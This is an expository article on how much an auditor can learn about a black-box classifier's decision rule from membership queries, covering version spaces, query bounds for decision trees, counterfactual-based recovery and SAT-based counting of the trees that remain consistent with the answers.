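# How much of a black-box classifier's decision rule remains unknown after querying it: counting the surviving hypotheses, from decision trees to neural networks

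## What does an auditor know about a hidden rule after asking it some questions?

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns a label, such as "spam" for an email or "refuse" for a loan application. It is a black box to anyone who can submit cases and read the labels but cannot see its code, parameters or training data. Regulators, researchers and customers usually have only this kind of access to the systems that companies run. An audit then yields a list of cases and their labels, but the auditor also wants some account of how the system treats cases nobody submitted.

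Yan and Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) describes a regulator who sends a lending company one applicant at a time, receives the model's decision on each, and tries to estimate a property of the model from as few exchanges as possible. Learning theorists call each exchange, in which the auditor chooses an input and reads its label, a *membership query*. They treat a yes/no rule as the set of inputs that get a yes, so each query tests whether an input belongs to that set. The systematic study of such queries goes back to Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), although Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning already allowed them (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, 2026).

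Other fields have studied the same problem under other names. Bshouty (2017), in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries*, lists eleven of these names, including combinatorial search and the guessing game, and begins with Robert Dorfman's 1943 scheme for finding syphilis among US recruits by testing pooled blood samples. By an "honest teacher", Bshouty assumes that every answer is the true label and that all the answers come from one fixed rule. A company violates this assumption if it swaps its model halfway through an audit or treats auditors differently from customers.

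### Eight applicants and 256 rules

A lender's model might use three yes/no features: whether the applicant has a steady income, is over forty, and has savings. These give $2^3 = 8$ possible profiles. We can write each profile as three digits in that order, so 110 is an applicant who has a steady income, is over forty, and has no savings. A rule assigns "approve" or "refuse" to each profile, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

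Suppose the auditor asks about 000 and the model refuses. That rules out the 128 rules that approve 000. Of the 128 that remain, 64 approve 110 and 64 refuse it, and the same even split holds for every other unasked profile, so the auditor has learned nothing about any other applicant. Each answer about a new profile halves the remaining rules in the same way. After seven answers two rules remain, and they differ on the one profile the auditor has not tried. The online textbook ArtInt states that, in general, a learner that admits every possible yes/no rule as a candidate can conclude nothing about examples it has not seen.

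The same arithmetic underlies the "no free lunch" theorems of machine learning, which *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) also illustrates with three binary attributes. Suppose the auditor has asked about five of the eight profiles in the loan example. Three profiles remain unlabeled, so eight rules are still possible. However the auditor fills in the three missing labels, none will be wrong under one of these rules, one will be wrong under three rules, two under another three, and all three under the last. The average error rate is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

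That average gives all eight rules equal weight, but in practice some may be more likely than others. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) gives a formula that relates how well a method generalizes to how closely its assumptions match the rules that actually occur. But an auditor cannot get a guarantee, whatever the average, if both labels for an unasked profile fit every answer so far, because no proof from those answers can rule out either label.

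An auditor can ask about every profile if there are only eight. But thirty yes/no features give more than a billion profiles, and a million answers would cover less than 0.1% of them. To learn about the rest, the auditor needs to either assume something about the rule or choose inputs at random.

### What an assumption about the rule adds

A *hypothesis class* is the set of rules to which the auditor assumes the hidden classifier belongs. Yan and Zhang's regulator, for example, might know that the company uses a linear classifier without knowing which one. The members of the class that agree with every answer received so far make up the *version space*:

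$$V = \{h \in H : h(x_i) = y_i \text{ for every question } x_i \text{ and answer } y_i\}.$$

The idea comes from *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977). Mitchell used it in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Each new example eliminates the candidate rules that conflict with it.

Now suppose the auditor assumes that the lender uses at most one of the three features. Eight rules fit this assumption, each a decision tree with at most one test: approve everyone, refuse everyone, and, for each feature, approve only applicants who have it or only those who lack it. The refusal of 000 leaves four of them: "refuse everyone" and the three rules that approve applicants with a given feature. If the auditor then asks about 110 and the model approves, only the income rule and the age rule remain.

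Both surviving rules refuse 001 and approve 111, two inputs the auditor has not asked about. These labels follow from the answers and the assumption, and anyone with the transcript can check the derivation. A statement that can be checked this way is a *certificate*. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding fact for candidate causal models, that whether all the survivors agree depends only on the survivors, so one can verify their agreement without knowing the true model.

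The income rule and the age rule disagree on the other four profiles (100, 101, 010 and 011). These profiles form the *disagreement region*, the set of inputs on which at least two members of the version space give different labels. A question about a profile outside this region gives the auditor no new information, since its answer is already known. A question about 100 ends the audit, because the income rule approves that applicant and the age rule refuses, so the auditor knows the labels of all eight profiles after three answers.

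All of this depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the hidden rule is in the class. Suppose the lender approves only applicants who have an income and are over forty. The model refuses 000, approves 110 and refuses 100. Only the age rule survives, and an auditor who trusts the count declares the audit finished. But the age rule is wrong about 010 and 011, a quarter of all profiles, so a single surviving candidate does not prove that the class contains the hidden rule. Asking about 010 as well would have emptied the version space, which proves that either the class or some answer was wrong, but the procedure did not require that question.

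A larger hypothesis class is more likely to contain the true rule, but the same data then settle fewer new cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, show this with rules that accept points inside a rectangle. Their example data settle the labels of two out of three new points when the rectangle's sides must be parallel to the axes, but none when the rectangle can be tilted. Very flexible classes, such as neural networks, almost certainly contain the true rule or something very close to it, but that flexibility also means an auditor needs many queries to draw conclusions about unseen inputs.

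### What a random sample adds

Random sampling doesn't require the auditor to assume a hypothesis class. To estimate the share of applicants a lender approves, the auditor draws applicants at random from the relevant population, queries the model on each and takes the average. Yan and Zhang use this as their baseline. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ queries is enough to keep the error within $\epsilon$ at a chosen confidence level. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, 738 applicants are enough, however complicated the model is. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses a related statistical method. Its auditor goes through a fixed pool of cases one at a time and stops once there is enough evidence on whether the model keeps within a fairness tolerance.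 In the most restricted setting, the auditor sees only the model's decisions.

The guarantee comes from the way the auditor picked the inputs, so it covers averages over the population but not any individual in it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a medical test result is in her own case, which she cannot learn from the test's average reliability. Similarly, a refused applicant cannot learn from an average guarantee how reliable the result is in her case.

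### Four measures of what is still unknown

The simplest measure is the number of rules in the version space, but this number depends on whether one counts trees or distinct rules. In *Approximate Optimal Active Learning of Decision Trees*, Huang and Jin (2025) start a worked example with 432 candidate trees over three yes/no features, although these features give only eight possible inputs and so only 256 different rules. At least 176 of the trees are therefore redundant, because they are *functionally equivalent* to others, meaning that they give the same label on every input even if they are written differently.

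The base-2 logarithm of the number of remaining candidates measures, in bits, what the auditor still doesn't know. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite the logarithm of this number as a common measure of ignorance in information theory. For any yes/no question, at least one of the two answers leaves half or more of the candidates, so no strategy is guaranteed to identify one rule among $N$ in fewer than $\log_2 N$ questions.

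The share of inputs still in dispute is a different kind of measure. It is the probability that an input drawn from the population falls in the disagreement region, and it is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether the audit has settled a particular kind of case.

Last, the auditor may care about one property of the rule and nothing else. Yan and Zhang write $\mu(h)$ for the value of that property under rule $h$ and define the *property diameter* of a version space as

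$$\mathrm{diam}_\mu(V) = \max_{h, h' \in V} \mu(h) - \mu(h').$$

The property being audited is demographic parity, the difference between two groups' approval rates. Once the diameter of the remaining range has fallen to $2\epsilon$, the auditor can stop and report the midpoint, which is within $\epsilon$ of the true value if the hidden rule is in the hypothesis class.

These measures can diverge because the first two only count rules, while the third depends on where the rules differ and the fourth on whether those differences affect one chosen number. The loan example shows how much the measures can diverge. In the table, the age gap is the approval rate among profiles over forty minus the rate among the rest, with all eight profiles equally common. "Two answers" means that the model has refused 000 and approved 110.

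| Candidates | Rules left | Bits | Profiles in dispute | Possible age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rules, no answers | 256 | 8 | 8 of 8 | −1 to 1 |
| All rules, two answers | 64 | 6 | 6 of 8 | −0.5 to 1 |
| At most one feature used, no answers | 8 | 3 | 8 of 8 | −1 to 1 |
| At most one feature used, two answers | 2 | 1 | 4 of 8 | 0 to 1 |
| At most one profile approved, no answers | 9 | 3.17 | 8 of 8 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

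In the fourth row, only the income rule and the age rule remain. The auditor is just one bit of information short of identifying the rule, but still cannot tell whether the lender ignores age or decides by age alone. The auditor needs no more queries to determine the overall approval rate, because both rules approve exactly half of the profiles.

The last row is the reverse case. Every profile is in dispute, but any two of the nine rules differ on at most two profiles, so an auditor who picked one of the nine at random would be right on at least six of the eight. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which the true rule survives alongside $n$ others, each wrong on a separate $1/n$ of the inputs, so that together their errors cover every input. Tosh and Dasgupta (2017), in *Diameter-Based Active Learning*, conclude that a learner who wants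 few errors should consider how much the surviving rules differ from one another rather than how much of the class is left.

The property diameter can also be wide when the auditor has a good estimate of the property. Yan and Zhang consider $2n$ applicants and a class that *shatters* them, meaning it contains a rule for every possible labelling. A random sample of $n$ applicants gives an accurate estimate of the model's current approval rate. But the company can later switch to another rule that matches all the answers it gave and treats the other $n$ applicants as it likes, which can change the gap between groups by as much as 1/2. A small diameter protects the auditor against such a switch, provided the new rule also comes from the class.

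In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) apply the property measure to language models that score text. They estimate the gap between two groups in how well the model ranks positive cases above negative ones. Their candidates are *surrogates*, smaller models trained to imitate the hidden one, whose scores must be close to every score received so far. The method looks for the surrogates with the largest and smallest gaps, then queries the texts on which those two differ most. On a hate-speech classifier into which the team had built a large disparity, the method needed 144 queries to bring the average error below 0.02, while stratified random sampling needed 5,956. However, the range between the two extreme surrogates is a weaker measure than Yan and Zhang's diameter, because it can miss the true gap if no surrogate imitates the hidden model well or if training fails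 to find the most extreme one. The method also uses scores, which give an auditor more information than labels alone.

### Right on every input, or right on most

Angluin separates two standards of success. *Exact identification* requires the learner to stop with a rule that matches the hidden one on every input. *Probably approximately correct* identification, which Angluin takes from Valiant, requires that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner produce a rule that disagrees with the hidden one on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs drawn from a given distribution.

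Exact identification can require far more queries than approximate identification requires examples. Suppose the possible rules over $n$ yes/no features each approve exactly one profile. If the model rejects every profile queried, each answer eliminates only one candidate, and Angluin shows that exact identification then takes $2^n - 1$ membership queries in the worst case. With twenty features, that is 1,048,575 queries, although the initial uncertainty is only twenty bits. For approximate identification, the number of random examples grows only in proportion to $n$. If all profiles are equally common, no examples are needed, because any guess from the class is wrong on at most two of the 1,048,576 profiles.

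Random inputs can also test a guess that the auditor has already made. In Angluin's framework, a learner can make an *equivalence query*, which proposes a complete rule and returns either a yes or an input on which the rule fails. Deployed classifiers don't answer such queries, but Angluin shows that random checks can be used instead. A proposed rule that is wrong on more than 5% of the population passes $q$ independent checks with probability below $0.95^q$, which drops under 5% at $q = 59$. The auditor doesn't need to assume a hypothesis class, but must choose the rule before drawing the sample. Passing the checks doesn't show where any remaining errors lie. If a minority makes up 4% of applicants, a rule that is wrong on all of them and right on everyone else has about a 9% chance of passing all 59 checks.

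## How many questions does it take to identify a small decision tree exactly?

A decision tree classifies a case by testing one feature at a time. Each outcome of a test leads to another test or to a *leaf*, which holds the label. The *depth* of a tree is the largest number of tests on any path from the root (the first test) to a leaf. Random checks can miss an error that affects few applicants. But an auditor who assumes the hidden rule is a tree of depth at most $d$ can rule out every error by asking enough membership queries.

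Identifying a decision tree of depth $d$ over $n$ yes/no features takes at least on the order of $2^d \log n$ queries in the worst case (logarithms are base 2). *Adaptive Exact Learning of Decision Trees from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon, 2019) gives an algorithm that needs about $2^{2d} + 2^d \log n$ queries, ignoring factors polynomial in $d$. One more level of depth at least doubles the number of queries, while doubling the number of features adds only about $2^d$.

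### One approved profile among 1,024

Suppose a lender's model uses ten yes/no features and the auditor knows that it approves at most one of the 1,024 possible profiles. That leaves 1,025 candidate rules, one that refuses everyone and one for each profile the model might approve. Each rule is a tree of depth at most ten, since ten tests are enough to single out a profile.

The auditor's initial uncertainty is just over ten bits, but if the model refuses everyone, each answer eliminates only one rule, as in Angluin's example with twenty features. After 1,023 refusals, two rules remain, "refuse everyone" and the rule that approves only the untested profile. The auditor therefore has to ask all 1,024 questions.

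The 1,024 refusals are also the shortest proof that the model refuses everyone. Learning theorists call a set of inputs a *teaching set* for a rule if no other rule in the hypothesis class gives the same labels on all of them. As Bshouty points out, the questions in any successful exact identification form a teaching set for the rule found, because otherwise a second rule would fit every answer. Any proof of exact recovery that relies only on labels and the assumed class therefore needs at least as many labels as there are inputs in the rule's smallest teaching set.

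The size of the smallest teaching set can vary greatly within one class. Each of the 1,024 rules that approve a single profile has a teaching set of one input, the approved profile, while "refuse everyone" needs all 1,024 inputs. The *teaching dimension* of a class is the size required by its hardest rule. *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions* (2015) gives the general form of this example, in which a class that contains the empty rule and $N$ rules with one positive input each has a teaching dimension of at least $N$.

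Finding a rule can take more questions than proving it. There are 2,002 decision trees with at most one test over 1,000 features. If the hidden tree approves exactly the applicants with a steady income, querying two applicants who differ only in income is enough to prove it, because they get different labels and only a test of income could separate them. But an auditor who doesn't know which feature matters needs at least 11 questions to be sure of finding the rule, since ten answers can distinguish only 1,024 rules.

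The number of queries in the worst case, $\mathrm{OPT}$, thus depends on both the number of candidates and the length of the proofs. Bshouty gives a bound that combines them:

$$\max(\mathrm{ETD}, \log |H|) \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\mathrm{ETD}}{\log \mathrm{ETD}} \log |H|.$$

$|H|$ is the number of rules in the class. A *specifying set* for a labelling is a set of inputs on which at most one rule in the class matches that labelling. The extended teaching dimension, $\mathrm{ETD}$, is the smallest specifying-set size that suffices for every labelling, including those that no rule in the class produces.

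Labellings outside the class matter because the strategy behind the upper bound may use them. As long as some question is sure to eliminate a reasonable share of the surviving rules, the auditor asks it. When no such question remains, the auditor labels every input by a majority vote of the surviving rules and asks about a specifying set for that labelling, which may not be in the class. If all the answers match the majority, at most one rule survives. If an answer differs, it eliminates nearly all the surviving rules.

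Moshkov (2022), in *Exact learning for infinite families of concepts*, proves a sharper division for infinite classes. To find the hidden rule's labels on $m$ given inputs, the auditor needs a number of membership queries that, in the worst case, either grows like $\log m$ or equals $m$. Growth is logarithmic exactly when, for some fixed number $r$, every consistent set of answers has a subset of at most $r$ answers that implies the rest. A cut-off on a credit score has this property with $r = 2$, because the highest refused score and the lowest approved score imply the other answers. A class of rules that each approve one input lacks this property, because no refusal follows from the other refusals.

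### Why the number of features matters so little

Most models could use many more features than they do. Suppose the hidden tree has depth at most $d$ but can test any of $n$ features. It might approve only applicants with one particular combination of values on $d$ features. If the model rejects every applicant queried, the auditor can't conclude that it rejects everyone until the queries have covered every combination of values on every set of $d$ features. Bshouty calls such a set of queries an $(n,d)$-universal set and puts its smallest possible size between order $2^d \log n$ and order $d\,2^d \log n$.

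The factor $2^d$ arises because each input shows only one of the $2^d$ combinations of values for a given choice of $d$ features. The logarithm comes from counting the possible columns in a table with one row per query and one column per feature. If two columns are identical, no query has given those two features different values, so the auditor cannot exclude a rule that approves only applicants who have the first and lack the second. A tree that may have two tests on a path can express such a rule, so identifying it requires all $n$ columns to differ. Since $m$ queries allow only $2^m$ different columns, $m$ must be at least $\log n$.

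Random inputs come close to this minimum. For $d = 3$ and 1,000 features, there are about 1.33 billion combinations to cover, and a random input contains any given one with probability 1/8. After 158 random inputs, the expected number of missing combinations is below one, so some set of 158 inputs covers them all. With a million features, the same calculation gives 313 inputs.

Separating every pair of trees takes more questions, because the auditor must cover combinations of $2d$ features. Attaching a copy of one depth-$d$ tree to each leaf of another gives a tree of depth $2d$ that describes the inputs on which the two disagree. For trees of depth three on 1,000 features, a suitable set of 2,478 of the $2^{1000}$ possible inputs is enough to identify any tree, and the auditor could choose them all in advance. However, working out the rule by comparing the answers with every candidate tree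 quickly becomes impractical as depth grows.

### Three ways to work out the rule

Kushilevitz and Mansour's algorithm avoids the list of candidates by rewriting the rule as a sum. Code a refusal as $+1$ and an approval as $-1$. For a set $S$ of features, the *parity* $\chi_S$ is $+1$ if an applicant has an even number of the features in $S$ and $-1$ if the number is odd. Every rule is a weighted sum of parities. The weight of a parity, its *Fourier coefficient*, is the average over all inputs of the rule's value times the parity's value. A lender who approves only applicants with an income ($I$) and an age over forty ($A$) follows the rule

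$$f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \chi_{I} + \tfrac12 \chi_{A} - \tfrac12 \chi_{IA}.$$

If savings is a third feature, the four parities that involve it all have weight zero.

A tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^{2d}+1$ nonzero coefficients, because each leaf contributes only parities of features on the path to it. The coefficients are also multiples of $1/2^d$, so an auditor can estimate one from random queries and round it to the exact value. The auditor still has to find which of the $2^n$ parities have nonzero coefficients. Kushilevitz and Mansour divide the parities into those that include the first feature and those that don't. They estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in each group by querying pairs of inputs that share their values on all later features. Squares can't be negative, so if the sum is zero, every coefficient in the group is zero. The algorithm eliminates such groups and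 divides the others by the next feature. In the loan example, starting with savings eliminates half the parities in one step.

Vitaly Feldman's algorithm fixes its questions in advance. It combines $k$ random inputs in all $2^k$ ways and queries the results, which form a small slice of the input space. On that slice the rule depends on only $k$ variables, so the algorithm can compute all of the restricted rule's coefficients from the labels. With good probability, a nonzero coefficient of the full rule appears among them with the right sign. The algorithm then repeats the queries on shifted copies of the slice. A shift may flip the coefficient's sign, depending on which features the coefficient's parity contains. On the order of $d \log n$ shifts are enough to identify those features.

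Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon reduce the number of queries by learning the shape of the tree separately from which features it tests. A tree of depth $d$ tests fewer than $V = 2^d$ different features. They assign the $n$ features at random to $8V^2$ bins and give all the features in a bin the same value. The probability that any two of the tree's features share a bin is below 1/16. Feldman's algorithm can then learn the rule over bins with a number of queries that doesn't depend on $n$. For each bin that matters, they already have two inputs that differ only in that bin and get different labels. Changing selected features within the bin identifies the relevant one in about $\log n$ queries, much like a binary search, which takes 10 steps for 1,000 features and 20 for a million.

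The table gives the query counts, where $\tilde O$ omits factors polynomial in $d$. The randomized methods have a small, adjustable chance of returning a wrong rule.

| Method | Queries | Randomized? |
|---|---|---|
| Kushilevitz and Mansour, deterministic version | $2^{18d+o(d)} \log n$ | No |
| Feldman, with a later improvement | $\tilde O(2^{2d}) \log n$ | Yes |
| Random bins, then one search per relevant feature | $\tilde O(2^{2d}) + 2^d \log n$ | Yes |
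| Relevant features first, then a polynomial over them | $2^{5.83d} + 2^{2d+o(d)} \log n$ | No |
| Lower bound for any method | order of $2^d \log n$ | – |

At depth three, $2^{18d}$ is about 18 quadrillion, so the first bound is only of theoretical interest. The random-bin method matches the lower bound, up to a constant, when $n$ is so large that its second term dominates. For smaller $n$, a gap remains between $2^d$ and $2^{2d}$.

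### Finding the rule without finding a small tree

These methods return a sum of parities or a polynomial. Either gives the label of every input, which is all that functional equivalence requires, but an auditor may also want a readable tree. A tree of depth at most three is easy to find because it tests at most seven features, and once those features are identified, a computer can search the possible trees.

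For larger trees, the search itself becomes the obstacle. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) settled a question that had been open since the 1990s. It shows that an efficient algorithm for finding a tree as small as the hidden one, even if the tree need only be approximately right, would give an efficient randomized algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Few computer scientists think SAT has such an algorithm.

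Their proof starts from a network of points and links. Each feature stands for a point, and the rule outputs yes exactly when an input marks the two ends of one link. They show that a suitably padded version of this rule has a small tree only if a small set of points touches every link, and finding such a set is a classic hard problem. Anyone who knows the network can compute every label, so queries don't help. The result holds even if the learner receives the entire rule, written out as an unnecessarily large tree.

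Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) prove in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* that the task stays NP-hard even when the returned tree may be larger than the hidden tree by any constant factor. The fastest known way to match the size exactly takes time $2^{O(n)}$. Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's 1989 algorithm takes time $n^{O(\log s)}$ for a hidden tree with $s$ leaves, but the tree it returns can have $n^{O(\log s)}$ leaves. These results concern accuracy under an arbitrary distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues note that a 2022 query algorithm runs in almost polynomial time when all inputs are equally likely.

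Choosing the inputs helps an auditor a great deal if the output doesn't have to be a small tree. Koch and colleagues list several polynomial-time query algorithms that return other kinds of formula. Random examples alone are probably not enough to do this in polynomial time. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows, under a cryptographic assumption, that no polynomial-time method can learn trees with up to $n$ leaves from random examples, whatever form its output takes.

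### What richer answers buy

So far, each query has returned one of two labels. More informative labels alone can greatly reduce the number of queries needed, as *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions* (Black, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) shows for trees that compare numerical features with thresholds. The auditor wants the label of every case in a fixed pool. If the tree has a constant number of leaves and each leaf has a different label, the number of queries grows like the number of features plus the logarithm of the number of cases. With only two labels, it can grow in proportion to the number of cases.

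For example, a lender might grant only loans between \$10,000 and \$10,100. If its model labels other requests "too small" or "too large", an auditor can find the approved band by binary search. If the model just refuses them, the refusals don't reveal that the band exists.

A *counterfactual explanation* is even more informative. It gives the differently labelled input closest to the one submitted. For the model that refuses everyone, one question is enough instead of 1,024, because the reply that no counterfactual exists shows that the model refuses every profile.

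*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) turns this into a method for recovering any tree or ensemble of trees exactly. The auditor submits the centre of the input space. If the nearest counterfactual differs in one feature, its value for that feature is a threshold, and the auditor splits the space there and repeats the procedure in each part. In the paper's two-feature example, the nearest counterfactual to the centre (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), so the first split is at 0.4 on the second feature. If a part has no counterfactual, every input in it has the same label, and the auditor stops querying it.

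They compare the cost with that of someone who already knows the tree and only has to prove it, much as a teaching set does for labels. For a tree with $n$ distinct thresholds in total, this can take as few as $2n+1$ queries, one for each threshold and one for each of $n+1$ leaves. The ratio between the two costs is the *competitive ratio*. If feature $i$ has $s_i$ of the thresholds, its worst-case value is

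$$\frac{2\prod_i (s_i+1) - 1}{2n+1}.$$

With one threshold per feature, this is 7 queries against 5 for two features, and 2,047 against 21 for ten. The number of queries multiplies because the nearest threshold may belong to a test near the bottom of the tree. Splitting the whole space there leaves the more important thresholds in both parts, so the auditor has to find them twice. Khouna and colleagues prove that no method that keeps dividing the space in this way has a better worst case, whichever points it queries.

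Their experiments took far fewer queries than the worst case. They trained random forests, whose trees vote on the label, on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Exact recovery took an average of 74 queries for forests of five trees with 487 nodes in total, and 148 for forests of fifty trees with 9,151 nodes. Two earlier methods that train a surrogate on counterfactuals used 3,000 queries each. Their surrogates agreed with the forest on 98% to 100% of test cases, without proof that they matched it elsewhere. The number of queries grew roughly as the number of nodes to the power 0.38, since large forests are repetitive and often equivalent to a much smaller tree. But COMPAS has only five features after processing, and they tested forests on no other dataset, so these counts are weak evidence about forests with dozens of features.

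Other explanations help less, or only with some questions. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies an auditor who wants to know whether changing one particular feature ever changes the label. Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, but this can miss a rare effect. In the ten-feature example, if the model approves only one profile, changing any given feature changes the label in one pair out of 512, and 300 random pairs have a 56% chance of missing it.

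For a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, one counterfactual is enough to answer the question. The nearest counterfactual lies in the direction of the weights from the input, so the two differ only in features whose weights aren't zero. *Anchors*, which describe a region around the input where the label stays the same, may add no information in the worst case, because the auditor can sometimes already infer the label of every point in the region.

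For trees, Yadav and colleagues use the path of tests that led to the label. The auditor changes one test result at a time to reach new branches, and the number of queries needed is at most proportional to the number of nodes. If the lender stores its single-approval rule as a chain of ten tests, the tree has eleven leaves, and eleven queries reveal the whole tree.

Finding the closest counterfactual is easy for a single tree but hard for ensembles, according to *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026). Khouna and colleagues used an exact solver called OCEAN, and *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) reports that it needs more computation per query as the ensemble grows. OCEAN also needs full access to the model, so the company would have to run such a solver itself, and the auditor would have to trust the output. The auditor can confirm with one membership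 query that a counterfactual has a different label. But if the company replies that no counterfactual exists, an auditor who wants to check this with labels alone must query all 1,024 profiles.

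## How can the surviving trees be counted without listing them?

An auditor who assumes that a lender's rule is a small decision tree could, in principle, list every tree and cross out those that contradict an answer. Huang and Jin work with full trees, in which every path from the root to a leaf has exactly $d$ tests. Such a tree has $1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{d-1} = 2^d - 1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves. Each test can use any of the $n$ features, even one that already appears higher on the same path, and each leaf can approve or refuse. These choices are independent of one another, so the number of trees is

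$$|H| = n^{2^d-1} \cdot 2^{2^d}.$$

For three features and depth two, there are $3^3 \cdot 2^4 = 27 \cdot 16 = 432$ trees. The class also covers rules that need fewer tests, because a tree can repeat a test or put the same label on neighbouring leaves. For example, 48 of the 432 trees refuse everyone.

A tree of depth $d+1$ consists of a root test and two trees of depth $d$, so each extra level squares the number of trees and multiplies it by $n$, the number of features. With five features there are 2,000 trees of depth two, 20 million of depth three and $2 \times 10^{15}$ of depth four. A program that checked a billion trees per second would need 23 days for the depth-four trees, and far too long for the $2 \times 10^{31}$ trees of depth five. Huang and Jin instead describe the whole class in one logical formula, whose number of variables only roughly doubles with each level, from 275 to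 555 to 1,115 for five features. Each solution of the formula represents a tree, and existing software can estimate the number of solutions without listing them.

### Writing the trees as a formula

Each variable in the formula is either true or false. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a *clause* joins literals with OR. A formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) joins clauses with AND. A *satisfying assignment* is a setting of the variables that makes the formula true. Logicians also call this a "model", so counting the satisfying assignments is called *model counting*, or #SAT.

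Huang and Jin begin with a variable $S_{u,i}$ for each test $u$ and feature $i$, which is true if test $u$ uses feature $i$. A depth-two tree over income, age and savings has three tests and therefore nine such variables. For each test, one clause requires at least one feature:

$$S_{u,1} \lor S_{u,2} \lor S_{u,3}.$$

Three more clauses, such as $\neg S_{u,1} \lor \neg S_{u,2}$, prevent a test from using two features. When there are only two labels, each leaf $v$ needs one variable $L_v$, which is true if the leaf's label is "approve" and false if it is "refuse". The formula now has thirteen variables and 432 satisfying assignments, one for each tree.

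To make use of an answer, the auditor has to trace an applicant's path through a tree that is still unknown. For every applicant $x$ who has been the subject of a query, Huang and Jin add a variable $R_u(x)$ for each test and leaf $u$, which is true if $x$ reaches $u$. One clause makes $R$ true at the root. In their trees, an applicant who has the tested feature goes left and one who lacks it goes right. Applicant 110 has an income, so the clause for an income test at the root is

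$$\neg S_{\text{root},\text{income}} \lor \neg R_{\text{root}}(110) \lor R_{\text{left}}(110).$$

If the root tests income and 110 reaches the root, then 110 reaches the left child. The formula has one such clause for each combination of test and feature, and together these clauses determine the correct path in any tree.

The last group of clauses records the label. If the model approves 110, every leaf $v$ gets the clause $\neg R_v(110) \lor L_v$, which means that the leaf approves if 110 ends there. If the model refuses 110, the clause contains $\neg L_v$ instead of $L_v$. In this small class, each answer adds seven variables and fourteen clauses: one for the root, nine for the tests and four for the leaves. A tree that contradicts any answer no longer corresponds to a satisfying assignment, so the formula has a solution exactly when at least one tree fits all the answers.

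### Why one tree can count several times

The clauses above are enough to find a surviving tree, but they can overcount the trees. They make $R_u(x)$ true at every node the applicant reaches, but they don't make it false at the other nodes. A solver can therefore mark 110 as also reaching a leaf on the other side of the tree, as long as that leaf has the right label. This gives the formula another satisfying assignment for the same tree, so the tree is counted more than once.

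Suppose the model refuses 000. Half of the trees, 216, survive, but the formula has 972 satisfying assignments. A tree whose four leaves all refuse accounts for twelve of these assignments, because every leaf has the label that the spurious marks require. A tree that refuses only at the leaf that 000 reaches accounts for one assignment.

This also distorts the comparison between possible questions. Of the surviving trees, 108 approve 111 and 108 refuse it, so asking about 111 next is certain to eliminate half of them. But the formula has 5,292 satisfying assignments in which 111 is refused and only 675 in which it is approved. An auditor who relied on those counts would reject one of the best available questions as badly unbalanced.

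*Projected counting* solves this problem. The auditor names the variables that matter, here the nine for tests and four for leaves, and counts the different settings of these variables that can be extended to a satisfying assignment of the whole formula. Assignments that differ only in their reachability marks then count as one. Another solution is to add clauses for the opposite direction, so that an applicant is marked as reaching a node only if the tests above it lead there. Each tree then determines every $R_u(x)$, so an ordinary count is correct.

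Huang and Jin describe reachability in both directions, but the clauses they print cover only one. Their software probably uses a fuller formula, because they report 324 clauses for the three-feature, depth-two class before the first query, while the printed clauses number only about 200 even after answers for all eight applicants. The first four counts in their worked example (432, 216, 108 and 72) also match the exact numbers of trees. Anyone rebuilding the method from the printed clauses would have to request projection explicitly, because the interface to the *ApproxMC model counter* in PySAT, a Python library that Huang and Jin use, counts over all variables by default.

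Duplicates were not a problem in the older work that this kind of encoding comes from. In 2018, Narodytska, Ignatiev and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Decision Trees with SAT*, looked for the smallest tree that classifies a set of training examples correctly. Their formula has a solution if some tree with $N$ nodes fits the examples. They lower $N$ until the formula has no solution, and the last tree found is the smallest. Each step needs only one satisfying assignment or a proof that there is none, so it doesn't matter how many times a tree appears.

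*SAT-based Decision Tree Learning for Large Data Sets* (Schidler and Szeider, 2024) compares several such encodings. In the 2018 version, the solver also has to work out the shape of the tree, which makes the formula grow with the square of the number of nodes. Florent Avellaneda's 2020 encoding, the closest to Huang and Jin's, fixes the shape as a full tree of a given depth, so the solver only has to fill in features and labels. Schidler and Szeider's own encoding records, for each pair of training examples and each level, whether the two are still on the same branch, without representing the tree itself. They prove that their formula has a solution exactly when a suitable tree exists, but its solutions don't match trees one to one. For instance, if two features split the examples in the same way, a single solution can mark both as used.

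Avellaneda's *Learning Optimal Oblique Decision Trees with (Max)SAT* extends this search for one optimal tree to trees whose tests combine several features in a weighted sum. An auditor can reuse the encodings to count the remaining trees, but first has to check that each tree is counted exactly once.

### Estimating the count with random parity constraints

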